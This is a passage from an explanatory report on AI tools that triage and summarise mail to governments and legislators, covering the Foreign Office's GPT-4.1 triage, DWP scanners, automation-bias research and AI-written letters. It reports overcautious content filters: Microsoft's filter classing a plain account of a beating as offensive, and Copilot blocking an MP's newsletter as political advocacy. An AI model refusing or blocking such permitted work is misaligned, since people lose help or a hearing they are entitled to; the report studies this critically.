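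Models may also accept people's own accounts of how serious their problems are. In a pilot for the pain study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the four models repeated that number in 61 to 100 percent of their answers. If a triage model does the same with letters, it will rank people who call their problem an emergency above people who understate theirs. Understatement may be more common in some groups than others, but even if it isn't, it's a poor reason to make someone wait longer for help.

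### From these tests to an inbox

Requests for aid and consumer complaints resemble casework because a person describes a problem in their own words and a model is used to decide what to do about it. The evidence from hospitals is less direct because professionals usually write the clinical cases, which removes much of the patient's dialect and style. The evidence from hiring is even less direct because résumés list qualifications in a standard form and nobody ranks constituents by merit.

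Most of the experiments also used short prompts and asked for a number, a choice or a yes-or-no answer. An office's tool would probably have longer instructions and might let the model reason before answering. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, the small advantage for black job applicants shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009. That is too little evidence to say that reasoning makes models fairer.

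A summary can lose the important part of a letter without any score changing, so summaries need their own tests. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), for example, compares the emotional tone of interviews with the tone of models' summaries for different demographic groups.

Policy letters are the hardest case because neither need nor merit makes one person's opinion deserve a closer reading than another's. Lukk's requests don't mention political affiliation, so they can't show whether a model would rank a supporter above an opponent. Kearney and colleagues found that both models answered identical factual questions, on subjects such as climate change, more liberally for Hispanic users than for white users, and more conservatively for black users. If this also happened when a model drafted replies, two constituents who asked the same question about a bill could get letters with different political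 slants.

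## The British Foreign Office's email triage tool

Since March 2024, software has done the initial triage of every email sent to the correspondence address of Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), about 30,540 a month. The tool's public record, FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* (2025), is unusually detailed. It lists the models and gives accuracy figures for many of them. British departments must publish such records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, as the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) explained in a case before the ICO, the information regulator.

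The FCDO is a ministry, but its mail overlaps with that of a legislator's office. Members of the public and members of Parliament both write to this address directly. Watts (2026) reports in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* that MPs and peers sent the government 181,927 pieces of correspondence in 2025, much of which began with a member of the public writing to an MP.

The record dates from 16 December 2025 and seems to describe a version from that November, so the tool may have changed since.

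### What happens to an email

Suppose a man in Leeds called Tesfaye Woldemariam emails the ministry to say that police abroad have held his brother for three weeks and that guards have beaten him. He is furious that the embassy hasn't called back. He pastes in two messages from his brother in Amharic and never quite asks a question.

After an ordinary spam check, one of the first steps is to decide whether the email needs a reply. The FCDO uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, for this. The model marks "No Response Required" as true or false and gives a reason and a citation. An email may not need a reply because its language is offensive or because it asks no policy question.

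Another GPT-4.1 prompt assigns a category, which determines whether the email should go to another department, get a standard reply or become a case. Other models look for the sender's details, the minister addressed, any countries mentioned, the main language and the theme. Software then copies the results into the ministry's case-management system. The tool can suggest a standard reply to a petition, but staff prepare and send every response.

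| Task | Model | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the email needs a reply | GPT-4.1 | 0.9 accuracy in acceptance testing |
| Choose a category | GPT-4.1 | About 0.6 accuracy |
| Identify what the writer wants, or the tone | GPT-4.1 | 1.0 accuracy in acceptance testing |
| Choose a theme | GPT-4.1 | No figure |
| Find the sender's name and email address in the header | Custom model, 83 training examples | 0.66 recall |
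| Find names, addresses and phone numbers in the email | Custom model, 322 training examples | 0.67 recall |
| Find the minister's name | Custom model, 95 training examples | 0.75 recall |
| Detect the main language | Microsoft's ready-made model | No figure |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that were right. Recall is the share of the relevant details that a model finds, so the header model misses about a third. Acceptance testing is a trial an organisation runs before putting a new version into use. The ministry doesn't say how many emails any of these trials included, and a perfect score suggests that the trial was small or easy.

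Another reason to be wary of the test scores is that the ministry says the old category model turned out to be about 0.34 accurate, but elsewhere the record gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same model. Its developers had trained it on 454 emails cut down to the part that showed the category. It may have scored 0.73 on similar extracts and 0.34 on whole emails, though the ministry doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4.1's 0.6 is a clear improvement on 0.34, but if it held for every email, the tool would still put about 12,200 a month in the wrong category.

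### Wrongful dismissals

Putting an email in the wrong category usually only delays it, because whoever receives it can send it on. A wrongful dismissal, in which the tool marks a message as needing no attention when it does, can mean that nobody ever deals with it. If the tool instead marks an email as needing a reply when it doesn't, this does little harm, because the person who opens it notices the mistake and loses about a minute.

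If the 0.9 accuracy held for every email, about 3,050 of these decisions would be wrong each month, including both emails wrongly dismissed and emails wrongly marked as needing a reply. The number wrongly dismissed depends on what share of the emails need a reply, which the ministry doesn't report. The table assumes that the model misclassifies 10 percent of the emails that need a reply and 10 percent of those that don't.

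| Emails that really need no reply | Wrongful dismissals a month | Share of all dismissals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,749 | 50% |
| 20% | 2,443 | 31% |
| 50% | 1,527 | 10% |

With the same accuracy, dismissals could therefore be right half the time or nine times in ten. The errors might also split differently. A cautious model could make nearly all its mistakes by marking emails for a reply they don't need, and wrongly dismiss very few.

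These numbers are illustrative. The 0.9 comes from a trial, possibly on emails testers chose for their difficulty, and live mail may be easier or harder. Errors also cluster, so if the model misclassifies a campaign email that 2,000 people send, it could make 2,000 mistakes at once. The figures also exclude any corrections by staff.

### Whose emails might go wrong

The FCDO does not give error rates for different groups of senders, and an overall figure can hide large differences. If the model were wrong about 8 percent of emails from five-sixths of senders and 20 percent of emails from the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 0.9, but the error rate for the smaller group would be two and a half times as high.

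The first place in Tesfaye's email where such differences could arise is his name. The ministry trained both of its name-finding models on some uncommon names, evidently because its developers expected trouble there, but 83 and 322 examples can't cover many of the world's names. The header model misses a third of details, and the ministry doesn't say whether these belong disproportionately to people with uncommon names. It lists wrong names and email addresses in the case system as the tool's main risk. A newer prompt also extracts the sender's details and may catch some of what the older models miss, but the ministry has no figures for it.

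His brother's messages are a second problem. The language-detection step looks for the email's main language, here English, and later steps may extract little from two lines of Amharic that say where the brother is. The ministry doesn't say what happens after detection to emails written entirely in another language, which is a notable gap for a foreign ministry.

Microsoft, which supplies the platform, runs a content filter on the inputs and outputs of the GPT prompts. If the filter flags an email as offensive or "too sensitive", the prompt returns nothing useful, and the ministry classes the email as offensive until someone checks it. A plain account of a beating could therefore be classed with abusive emails, as could an angry letter from someone with good reason to be angry. The filter may also misread some dialects more than others, as older hate-speech detectors did.

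Finally, he asks no policy question. People who write to governments for a living know to end with "What is the government's position on this?" Someone in distress may just describe what happened and assume the request is obvious. The stated rule gives an advantage to people who know to ask such a question, though whether GPT-4.1 would dismiss an email without one depends on the exact prompt, which isn't public.

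Tesfaye would have trouble discovering any of this. The ministry says the tool doesn't affect anyone's right to challenge the response they receive, but if it wrongly dismisses his email, he has no response to challenge. The tool also deletes its data after 60 days, so a later auditor would have to rely on the case system, which may not contain emails that never became cases.

### Two tools that look for urgent messages

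DWP, which runs Britain's benefits system, also uses AI to sort mail, but its aim is to find people who may need help sooner. Its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025) describes a tool that reads about 25,000 scanned documents a day, including handwritten letters. The tool removes personal data, then looks for signs of eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide risk, domestic abuse or financial hardship. Staff get a daily list of flagged letters, look at the originals and decide whether to step in.

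This scanner adds to the department's ordinary process without replacing it, so if it misses a letter, the sender loses the chance of faster help but the letter stays in the queue. The Foreign Office's "No Response Required" step, by contrast, identifies emails that can leave the queue, which makes the same error rate more dangerous there.

The scanner may still be unreliable, and DWP publishes no accuracy figures for it. Developers tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed, and adjusted it until it made no mistakes on the test set. Analysts check the people it flags, but that check can't find anyone it missed. Removing names from a letter leaves other clues about the sender. The Independent reported that the department doesn't tell claimants about the scanning, which worried the charity Turn2us.

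A second DWP tool, *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025), has better figures. It covers about 2 million messages a month from people claiming Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and uses a simple statistical model that adds up weights for particular words and phrases. In 2024, it flagged 79.7 percent of urgent messages (its recall), and 15.3 percent of the messages it flagged were urgent (its precision). For every 1,000 urgent messages, it missed 203 and raised about 4,400 false alarms. That many false alarms is reasonable if each takes a minute to read and a missed message could lead to serious harm.

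The true recall may be lower because the training labels came from staff who had flagged only messages with certain keywords. An urgent message without those words could therefore count as non-urgent in both training and testing. DWP also names non-standard spelling as a risk, but says staff reply to every message anyway. Both DWP records list an equality assessment. The Foreign Office's record lists a data protection assessment and studies of savings and benefits, but no equality assessment.

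### Does human review catch the mistakes?

The Foreign Office's main answer to all these risks is that people check the tool's work. According to the FCDO, staff review every email after triage and can overwrite the tool's predictions, and colleagues check the information before a response goes out. If the tool wrongly dismisses an email, no response goes out, so of these two checks only the first can catch the mistake. The ministry doesn't say whether staff read the whole email during that review or just glance at the model's reason.

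Reading all 30,540 emails a month would take 509 hours at one minute each, the full working time of more than three people. At three minutes each, it would take about ten people. Duplicate campaign emails would reduce this. The ministry also says the tool saves several hours of manual work a day for multiple members of the team. Much of the saving probably comes from less data entry, though some may come from reading less.

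Even a reviewer who reads every word may defer to the label. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested it at the University of Washington with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five job applicants. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified black, Hispanic or Asian men, and one was unqualified. The researchers faked the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias.

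For well-paid jobs, people favoured the white candidates 49 percent of the time without AI. That rose to 75 percent when the AI moderately favoured white candidates, almost exactly the AI's own rate. It rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates. In some conditions, even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

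The University of Washington (2025) also announced that bias fell by 13 percent when people first took a test of their unconscious associations. This figure is a weak basis for a training programme because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how often reviewers would follow the AI when it makes an obvious mistake. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and the participants had no stake in the jobs. A reviewer who reads that someone's brother is jailed abroad has a good reason to overrule the label. The hiring result is more relevant to borderline emails, where either decision looks defensible and the software's suggestion can determine which one the reviewer makes.

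Professionals don't necessarily do better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some got advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and others from one that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned the first group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough.

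Evidence from people doing their real jobs is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Denmark's largest job site, where an AI proposes candidates. They measured how often women made the list relative to men, with 1 meaning parity. On the jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's list, its top candidates scored 0.71, and the candidates they contacted from it scored 0.79. Review closed a little over a quarter of the distance to parity. Recruiters chose when to consult the list, so the comparison isn't randomised. The site also hid names and photos from them, so a correspondence team that can see the sender's name might do worse.

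Other research also suggests that experts defer less to AI. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the general public.

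People are also less likely to overrule an AI when doing so makes more work for them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. For the Foreign Office, though, accepting a wrong label and rejecting a correct one aren't equally bad, and overruling "No Response Required" creates the same kind of extra work, because somebody then has to deal with the email.

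The type of error mattered even more. People caught 82 percent of mistyped figures but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules to spot. Deciding whether an email deserves an answer is closer to catching the second kind of error.

These rates give a rough idea of how many errors review might catch. The middle row of the earlier table shows 2,443 wrongful dismissals a month. If reviewers accepted wrong labels as rarely as the cadets did, about 200 would remain. At the general public's rate, about 440 would. If reviewers caught only 31 percent, nearly 1,700 people a month would still go unanswered. None of these experiments involved reading letters, so the range mostly shows how widely the number of missed errors could vary even if "staff review every email."

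Reviewers can also add their own bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites research in which a defendant's race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, and black defendants received longer sentences. Warnings about bias may help a little. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues found that 48 non-experts made fairer parole decisions with AI advice and a display of its possible ethnic bias than they did alone. But the researchers had balanced the advice in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that people can correct a biased tool.

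The Foreign Office could answer much of this by calculating how often staff overwrite each prediction, which it may already be able to do. If the category model is right 60 percent of the time, careful reviewers should be changing about 40 percent of its categories. If they change only 5 percent, they are probably approving mistakes. For dismissals, the ministry would also need someone to read a random sample without seeing the model's prediction.

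Departments have little outside pressure to do this. As Watts points out, the only performance measure in the government's annual correspondence data is whether replies are on time. Departments met their deadline of 20 working days in 71 percent of cases in 2025, according to Public Digital's *Why the UK Government correspondence system fails citizens* (2026). Those data cover letters from MPs and peers, so the figure wouldn't change if the tool wrongly dismissed Tesfaye's email.

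## AI mail tools in Congress and Westminster

Legislators' offices don't publish records like the Foreign Office's, so the evidence on how they use AI comes from journalism, official testimony and companies' sales pages. Staff clearly use chatbots to write and summarise, and offices can buy mail software that groups messages by theme. There is very little evidence that any office routinely lets AI rank constituents' letters by priority, although officials have discussed it and one company says its product can do it.

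### Chatbots in congressional offices

Both chambers of Congress let staff use Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Anthropic's Claude. The most detailed account of what staff do with them is a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers and obtained internal policies. They found that the House had bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and staff were using about half. At the December 2025 hearing where Noveck testified, Representative Stephanie Bice, the chair, said 150 members' offices already had licences and every office could get them from January.

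The investigation lists sorting constituent mail among staff uses of AI, but its examples are all of other work, such as finding reporters' contact details, writing amendments and preparing questions for hearings. Some offices may well sort mail with a chatbot, but there is no public data on how many do, or on whether they sort by subject or by importance.

Offices also differ too much for an average to describe any one of them well. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, who trains congressional staff, says some offices have fully adopted AI and others have banned it. Many staffers had still never written a prompt. State legislatures, where researchers ran most of the American audit studies, often have no AI rules. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything,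 including constituent email.

The Senate has approved Copilot Chat, but the chatbot can't search email by itself and has access only to what a user gives it, according to the Senate's March 2026 memo, reproduced in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. A staffer could paste in 50 letters and ask which look urgent, but someone would have to repeat this for every batch. The House may be closer to automatic sorting, since Ward told the December hearing that the House was preparing to introduce an AI platform connected to offices' Outlook accounts.

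POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* found no payments to OpenAI, Anthropic or several other AI companies in the Senate spending data it had processed, which ran from October 2024 to March 2026. POPVOX warns that this doesn't prove the Senate wasn't using those companies' tools.

### Software that already holds the mail

Correspondence software is a more convenient place to sort mail because the letters are already in it. FiscalNote sells one such system, Fireside Federal, for congressional offices. It advertises built-in AI that "thematically groups mail" and suggests reply templates, but it doesn't advertise ranking by urgency.

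Grouping can still affect who waits, even when nobody ranks the letters. Suppose the software puts 400 emails about a farm bill in one group and finds a template that answers them all. Staff can clear the group in a few minutes, so they have a reason to do it first, particularly if the office judges itself by how quickly it replies. A letter about an unusual problem fits no group and has no template, so it waits until someone has time to write an answer.

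Other developers want to go further. More than 20 presented ideas at a House technology event in September 2025, and Ward told the hearing that some had tools to sort mail automatically and detect constituents' sentiment. But a small group of approved companies holds all the House's constituent records, and newer developers can't get them without those companies' cooperation. Ward proposed a data store controlled by the House, which each member could open to any approved tool. The House has reason to be careful, since one member had permanently lost every constituent record because of a vendor's technical problems. But if the House builds the store, offices could add a sorting tool without replacing their mail software.

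The U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Hackathon Report*, from the previous year's event, had already recommended using AI to "categorize and prioritize" both personal messages and campaign emails. It also recommended automatic triage of casework and, separately, rules to control AI bias. These suggestions came out of a five-hour public meeting, so they are evidence that people want such tools, but they don't show that offices have them.

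### What staff may tell a chatbot

The House adopted an AI policy in September 2024. The Committee on House Administration's *CHA, CAO Announce House of Representatives AI Policy* (2024) describes its purpose, but the policy isn't public. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, the Senate doesn't publish its policy either, and neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools. Outsiders therefore know the detailed rules mostly from the Post's description.

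Under the current House guidance, staff may not put sensitive material such as constituent information into a chatbot. They may use one to help draft a reply to a constituent, but without identifying the constituent. This leaves some doubt about how much of a letter they may enter. If the rule covers only details that identify the sender, staff could remove the name and address and paste in the rest. If "constituent information" includes a person's illness or immigration status, staff could hardly use a chatbot to rank casework, because those facts make one letter more urgent than another.

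On the narrower reading, the rule would remove one source of bias. A chatbot that isn't given the names can't rank Jake above DeShawn because of them. It also can't look up whether the writer is a donor or use the address to guess income. But dialect, fluency and the kind of problem a person describes could still affect the ranking, and the staff who work through the ranked list would see the names again.

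The rule also has drawbacks. If the woman whose disability payments stopped writes a third time without mentioning her earlier letters, a chatbot that isn't given her name will treat the letter as a new complaint. Removing names by hand would also take staff more than eight hours a week, assuming 500 individually written letters at a minute each, and they would have to look through every letter they wanted the chatbot to sort. A program could do it faster, but it would probably miss some names, as the Foreign Office's models do.

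It is unclear whether the rule covers the mail software, which has to identify constituents because it stores their records and sends their replies. Ward's written testimony describes two routes for approving technology. One is a security review for cloud services that the House doesn't develop, own or have under contract. Mail software goes through the other, a contract with its own standards and about 115 required features. Neither route settles whether an AI feature inside the mail software counts as a chatbot. If it doesn't, the rule would be strictest for the tools least suited to ranking a whole inbox. One office might remove names before using Claude while another uses a sorting feature that can see every sender's name, address and past letters.

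Another House safeguard, which looks more relevant, is the Committee on House Administration's statement that decisions with significant impact "must ultimately rest with human experts". This works when a staffer opens a letter and decides not to answer it, but it does little for a letter ranked so low that nobody opens it.

Most staffers told the Post that they didn't know the rules, and a former senior aide described a "free-for-all" in an office that subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude. Staff who break the rules can in theory lose their jobs or their access to the tools, but nobody the reporters asked could name a case of formal discipline. Enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves. Some offices do more, such as Senator Elissa Slotkin's, which requires AI training, bars staff from uploading constituents' personal information, and holds unannounced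 checks.

### Westminster's inbox experiments

In Britain, MPs have asked for help sorting their email, and Parliament has tried to provide it. In Hansard's *Technology* (2025), part of the official record of debates, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah complained that Copilot kept offering to write emails to her constituents but wouldn't manage an inbox "flooded with lobbyist spam and by Russian and Chinese bots". Nick Smith, answering for the commission that oversees the Commons, said tests had taken place but Copilot was unlikely to be the solution. When Onwurah raised the subject again three months later, in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), Smith said Parliament's digital service was working with MPs on using technology to "filter, prioritise and manage our correspondence and casework".

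*Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026) describes an experimental inbox agent that the digital service built for a single MP. It was meant to sort emails into casework, policy or campaign mail, and everything else, then forward casework to a caseworker and draft template replies to policy and campaign mail. The service never put it into live use because it was too expensive and complicated to run in Microsoft's software for building agents. The service is now rebuilding it with a cheaper Microsoft tool.

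The agent was designed to group mail, and Davies's description does not suggest that it would have ranked casework by urgency. It could still misroute an email about both stopped benefits and a bill, because the email would fit two of its three categories.

UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members* announces advice for MPs who want to use AI. *Human First, AI Aware*, published on w4mp, a website for MPs' staff, includes a July 2026 summary of the current advice. Staff who sign in with a parliamentary account may enter even highly restricted material into Copilot Chat, but they shouldn't paste a constituent's email into a chatbot they have signed up for on standard terms. Westminster mostly restricts which chatbots staff may use for constituents' information, whereas the House of Representatives restricts what information they may enter. The British approach protects privacy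 if the approved tool is secure, but it doesn't prevent a constituent's name from affecting the tool's output.

The w4mp note lists categorising casework by topic among the more reasonable uses of AI, and says people should handle or heavily adapt replies on sensitive subjects. It doesn't discuss ranking letters by urgency. It also says no official rule requires MPs to disclose their use of AI, so a constituent may never learn that software sorted their letter. Parliament couldn't easily find out how common this is either. The House of Commons Commission (2025) said everyone with a parliamentary account had Copilot Chat and that nobody kept records of how people used it.

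Much therefore depends on each MP. The ICO's *Guidance for the use of personal data by elected representatives* (2022) explains that every MP is legally a "controller" of the personal data they use, so they are responsible for how their office handles it. MPs' attitudes vary as widely as those in Congress. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, Mike Reader, who receives more than 500 emails a week, defends using ChatGPT for casework but says he doesn't give it constituents' personal data. Charlotte Nichols avoids AI for casework because of the data risks, and thinks checking everything it produces "sounds like more work, not less".

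### Frontbench and the claim to rank every email

The clearest claim that a product ranks legislators' mail comes from the British company Starlight AI. In a promotional article, *Can AI rebuild trust in politics?*, the company says its Frontbench software ranks all of an MP's emails by priority, files them in folders, separates mass campaigns from casework and drafts replies in the MP's own style for a person to approve. The company says 20 MPs and ministers from several parties had registered to try it by August 2026.

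Registering for a trial doesn't mean using the software every day. The article is also an advertisement, and it doesn't give accuracy figures or explain how Frontbench identifies urgent emails. Starlight AI promises that MPs will "never miss urgent casework", but a ranking can't guarantee that. If the software wrongly classes an urgent email as routine, the email goes near the bottom, where staff are least likely to notice the mistake.

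The article also says Frontbench can show a constituent's full history of contact with the office and is "entirely configurable", but it doesn't say whether that history affects the ranking. If it does, a letter from someone who has written ten times might rank higher because the problem is still unsolved, or lower because the office considers the writer a nuisance. An MP's staff would need to know which before relying on the order. Two MPs with different settings could also get very different rankings for the same letter.

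The table separates grouping from ranking in the tools and proposals with public descriptions.

| Tool or proposal | Groups mail | Ranks by priority | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireside Federal | By theme | Not advertised | On sale to congressional offices |
| CaseCompass | Casework, by agency and problem | No | Pilot with 14 House offices |
| House hackathon ideas, 2024 | Proposed | Proposed | None |
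| Commons inbox agent | Into three categories | Not part of the design described | Built for one MP, never used live |
| Frontbench | Into folders, with campaigns separate | Yes, according to its maker | 20 MPs and ministers registered for a trial |
| General chatbots | If staff supply the letters | If staff ask for it | The Post mentions sorting but gives no example |

Ranking may be more common than this suggests, since a staffer can ask a chatbot which of today's emails matter most without leaving a public record. But the evidence does not show that AI already decides whose letters Congress or Parliament reads.

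### What a summary leaves out

AI can also change whose views a legislator hears even when everybody gets a reply. Suppose an MP receives 1,000 emails about a housing bill, and staff answer them all. Copies of a campaign email supporting the bill make up 700 of them. Of the other 300, which people wrote themselves, 120 support the bill, 150 oppose it, and 30 are from mobile-home residents who take no side but say one clause would make them easier to evict. The MP reads only an AI summary, which could count the emails in several ways.

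| How the summary counts | Support | Oppose | Worried about the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every email equally | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Each campaign template once | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Every email equally, leaving out views below 5% | 82% | 15% | Not mentioned |

Depending on how campaign emails are counted, the MP could be told that constituents overwhelmingly support the bill or that half of them oppose it, without a counting error in either case. The 700 campaigners are real people who chose to send the email, but they put less work into it than the people who wrote their own. Somebody has to decide how much that difference matters. Starlight AI says Frontbench can brief MPs on constituents' views from the thousands of emails they receive, but does not say how it counts campaign emails in those briefings. If the software has a default method, an MP could use it without knowing there were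 other options.

A short summary can easily drop the letters from residents of mobile homes because they are a small share of the mail, but these residents may be the only people telling the MP something new about the bill.

Scoring letters by sentiment can also introduce mistakes. Someone who writes "I'm heartbroken that you might vote against this bill" sounds negative but supports the bill. A tool that confused tone with position would count that person as an opponent.

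Filters meant to keep chatbots out of politics are another risk. Davies reports that Copilot blocks some requests that look like political advocacy and stopped one MP from writing a newsletter. The Post found that the House's version will not criticise parties or politicians. These examples involve writing new text, and there is no public evidence that the filters interfere with summarising mail. But many policy letters are political advocacy, and they often criticise a party harshly. If a filter blocked the harshest letters, the summary would make constituents seem more contented than they are.

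Automatic answers can also let new arguments go unnoticed. Starlight AI says Frontbench can send a policy question to the MP's research service, then reuse the guidance for every later question on that issue until party policy changes. This saves researchers from answering the same question 50 times. But if a later constituent points out a flaw that nobody had considered, they could receive the standard answer without a researcher seeing the point, unless whoever approves the reply notices it.

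Even a perfect summary of the mail covers only the minority of constituents who write. Neblo told the December hearing that as ordinary people withdraw, only organised interests and party activists are left to tell Congress what they want. Frontbench's maker nevertheless presents its briefings as a way to learn what "your constituents think". Ward suggested that emails inviting a member to cosponsor a bill could include the number of constituents who had written about it, perhaps 500, with a breakdown of their sentiment. A member could easily mistake that figure for a poll result, although a single well-organised campaign might have produced most of the letters.

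Legislators don't read every letter without AI either. In Abernathy's survey, many House offices sent the member no mail report, and few separated support from opposition. A language model could count both sides, report how many emails came from campaigns, and list unusual points with links to the original letters. It could also translate letters that nobody in the office can read, as the 2024 hackathon report recommends. A model instructed to do all this could give a legislator more information than most offices' reports do now. The woman whose disability payments stopped might then be more than part of the count beside "Social Security", if the summary included both her missing payments and her opinion of the bill.

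## Letters written with AI

The Guardian reported in November 2026 that about half the emails to one British Labour MP's office now involve AI. "It started as a trickle in 2024 and now it's an onslaught," said Hollie Wickens, a senior caseworker there, quoted in EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). Wickens said the team takes longer to handle complaints and requests because of these emails.

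The figure is rough because staff can count only the AI they notice, and "some form of AI" could mean anything from corrected spelling to a letter that a chatbot wrote from a single sentence. But other public bodies describe the same thing. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales.

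AI could give people who write badly a better chance of getting a reply. It could also give a new advantage to people who use it well, and make everyone wait longer.

### Help for people who struggle to write

A chatbot could have helped Tesfaye Woldemariam, the invented sender in the Foreign Office example, by translating his brother's messages, softening his angry tone and adding a clear request. Those changes would have removed most of the reasons a triage tool might dismiss his letter. A chatbot could also have suggested that the woman whose disability payments stopped send her opinion of the bill separately, so that a caseworker would see the rest of her letter.

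There is some sign that people use AI to write to government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) describes German claimants who now challenge benefit decisions more often because challenges have become easy to write. The paper reports no evidence that these claimants win more often, so being able to complain more easily may not get people more help.

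The help doesn't reach everyone either. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the British population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026. More than a third had not, and people who have tried a chatbot once may not trust it with a letter about their benefits. An article from Purdue University on early survey research concludes that politics remains out of reach for many people who have historically lacked a voice, even when the AI tools seem easy to use.

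### An experiment with GPT-3

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested AI-written letters on American state legislators in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, their account for Brookings, describes how students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on those letters and had it write new ones. Cornell's announcement of the results, *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), reports that GPT-3 wrote 100 letters for each side of each issue.

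Kreps and Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between letters written by AI and letters written by people. They made up the senders' names by combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023).

Offices answered 17.3 percent of the students' letters and 15.4 percent of GPT-3's, a small but statistically significant gap. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health. GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies on education, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 points lower than the students'.

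Kreps and Kriner treat a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, but it is only a rough sign because an office can answer a letter it doubts. For example, GPT-3 wrote one letter as a single father named "Rebecca Johnson", and the legislator replied to ask about the name but also requested a meeting. Current models would rarely make such a mistake with a name, so the experiment is best read as showing what a much weaker model could already do.

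It also provides little evidence on whether AI narrows the gap between good and poor writers. The human letters came from Cornell undergraduates, who presumably write well, and not from people who struggle to write. GPT-3's letters got replies at nearly the same rate as the students', which suggests that a poor writer could have come close to that rate by using it. A direct test would take letters by second-language writers, send some as written and others after a chatbot had edited them, and compare the replies.

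### Longer letters and a higher cutoff

Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand on government services that officials or reputable outside sources blamed on AI. Requests became longer or more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The cases show that officials in many countries think they are seeing the same problem, but not that AI caused the surges. The researchers included only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

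Length matters to a legislator's office because reading time is limited. *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) used a selection of letters, averaging 97 words, that people had sent to American officials through Resistbot, a service for writing to legislators quickly. Suppose an office gets 300 such letters in a week and has time to read 200, or about 19,400 words. If half the letters grow to 500 words, the office can read only about 65 in the same time.

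A higher cutoff also widens the relative gap between senders, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Here, DeShawn's chance of being read would fall from about 93 percent of Jake's to about 83 percent. Staff can skim, so the real change would probably be smaller.

Writing a long letter takes effort, and Kreps and Kriner point out that this effort has traditionally shown legislators how much people care about an issue. A chatbot removes most of the effort and makes organised campaigns harder to recognise. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, received 21.7 million comments on its proposed changes to net neutrality rules. Only 6 percent were unique, so the mass campaigns were easy to spot.

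A campaign can now have a language model word every letter differently. In the earlier housing-bill example, counting the campaign's template once put support at 40 percent. If AI had reworded all 700 copies, software that looks for near-identical text might count them as separate letters, raising apparent support to 82 percent.

Letters written with AI do less harm to casework, because the effort put into a letter was never a good measure of need. Someone who is ill and has just lost an income may manage only two lines. The caseworker also has to check the problem with the agency, whoever wrote the letter.

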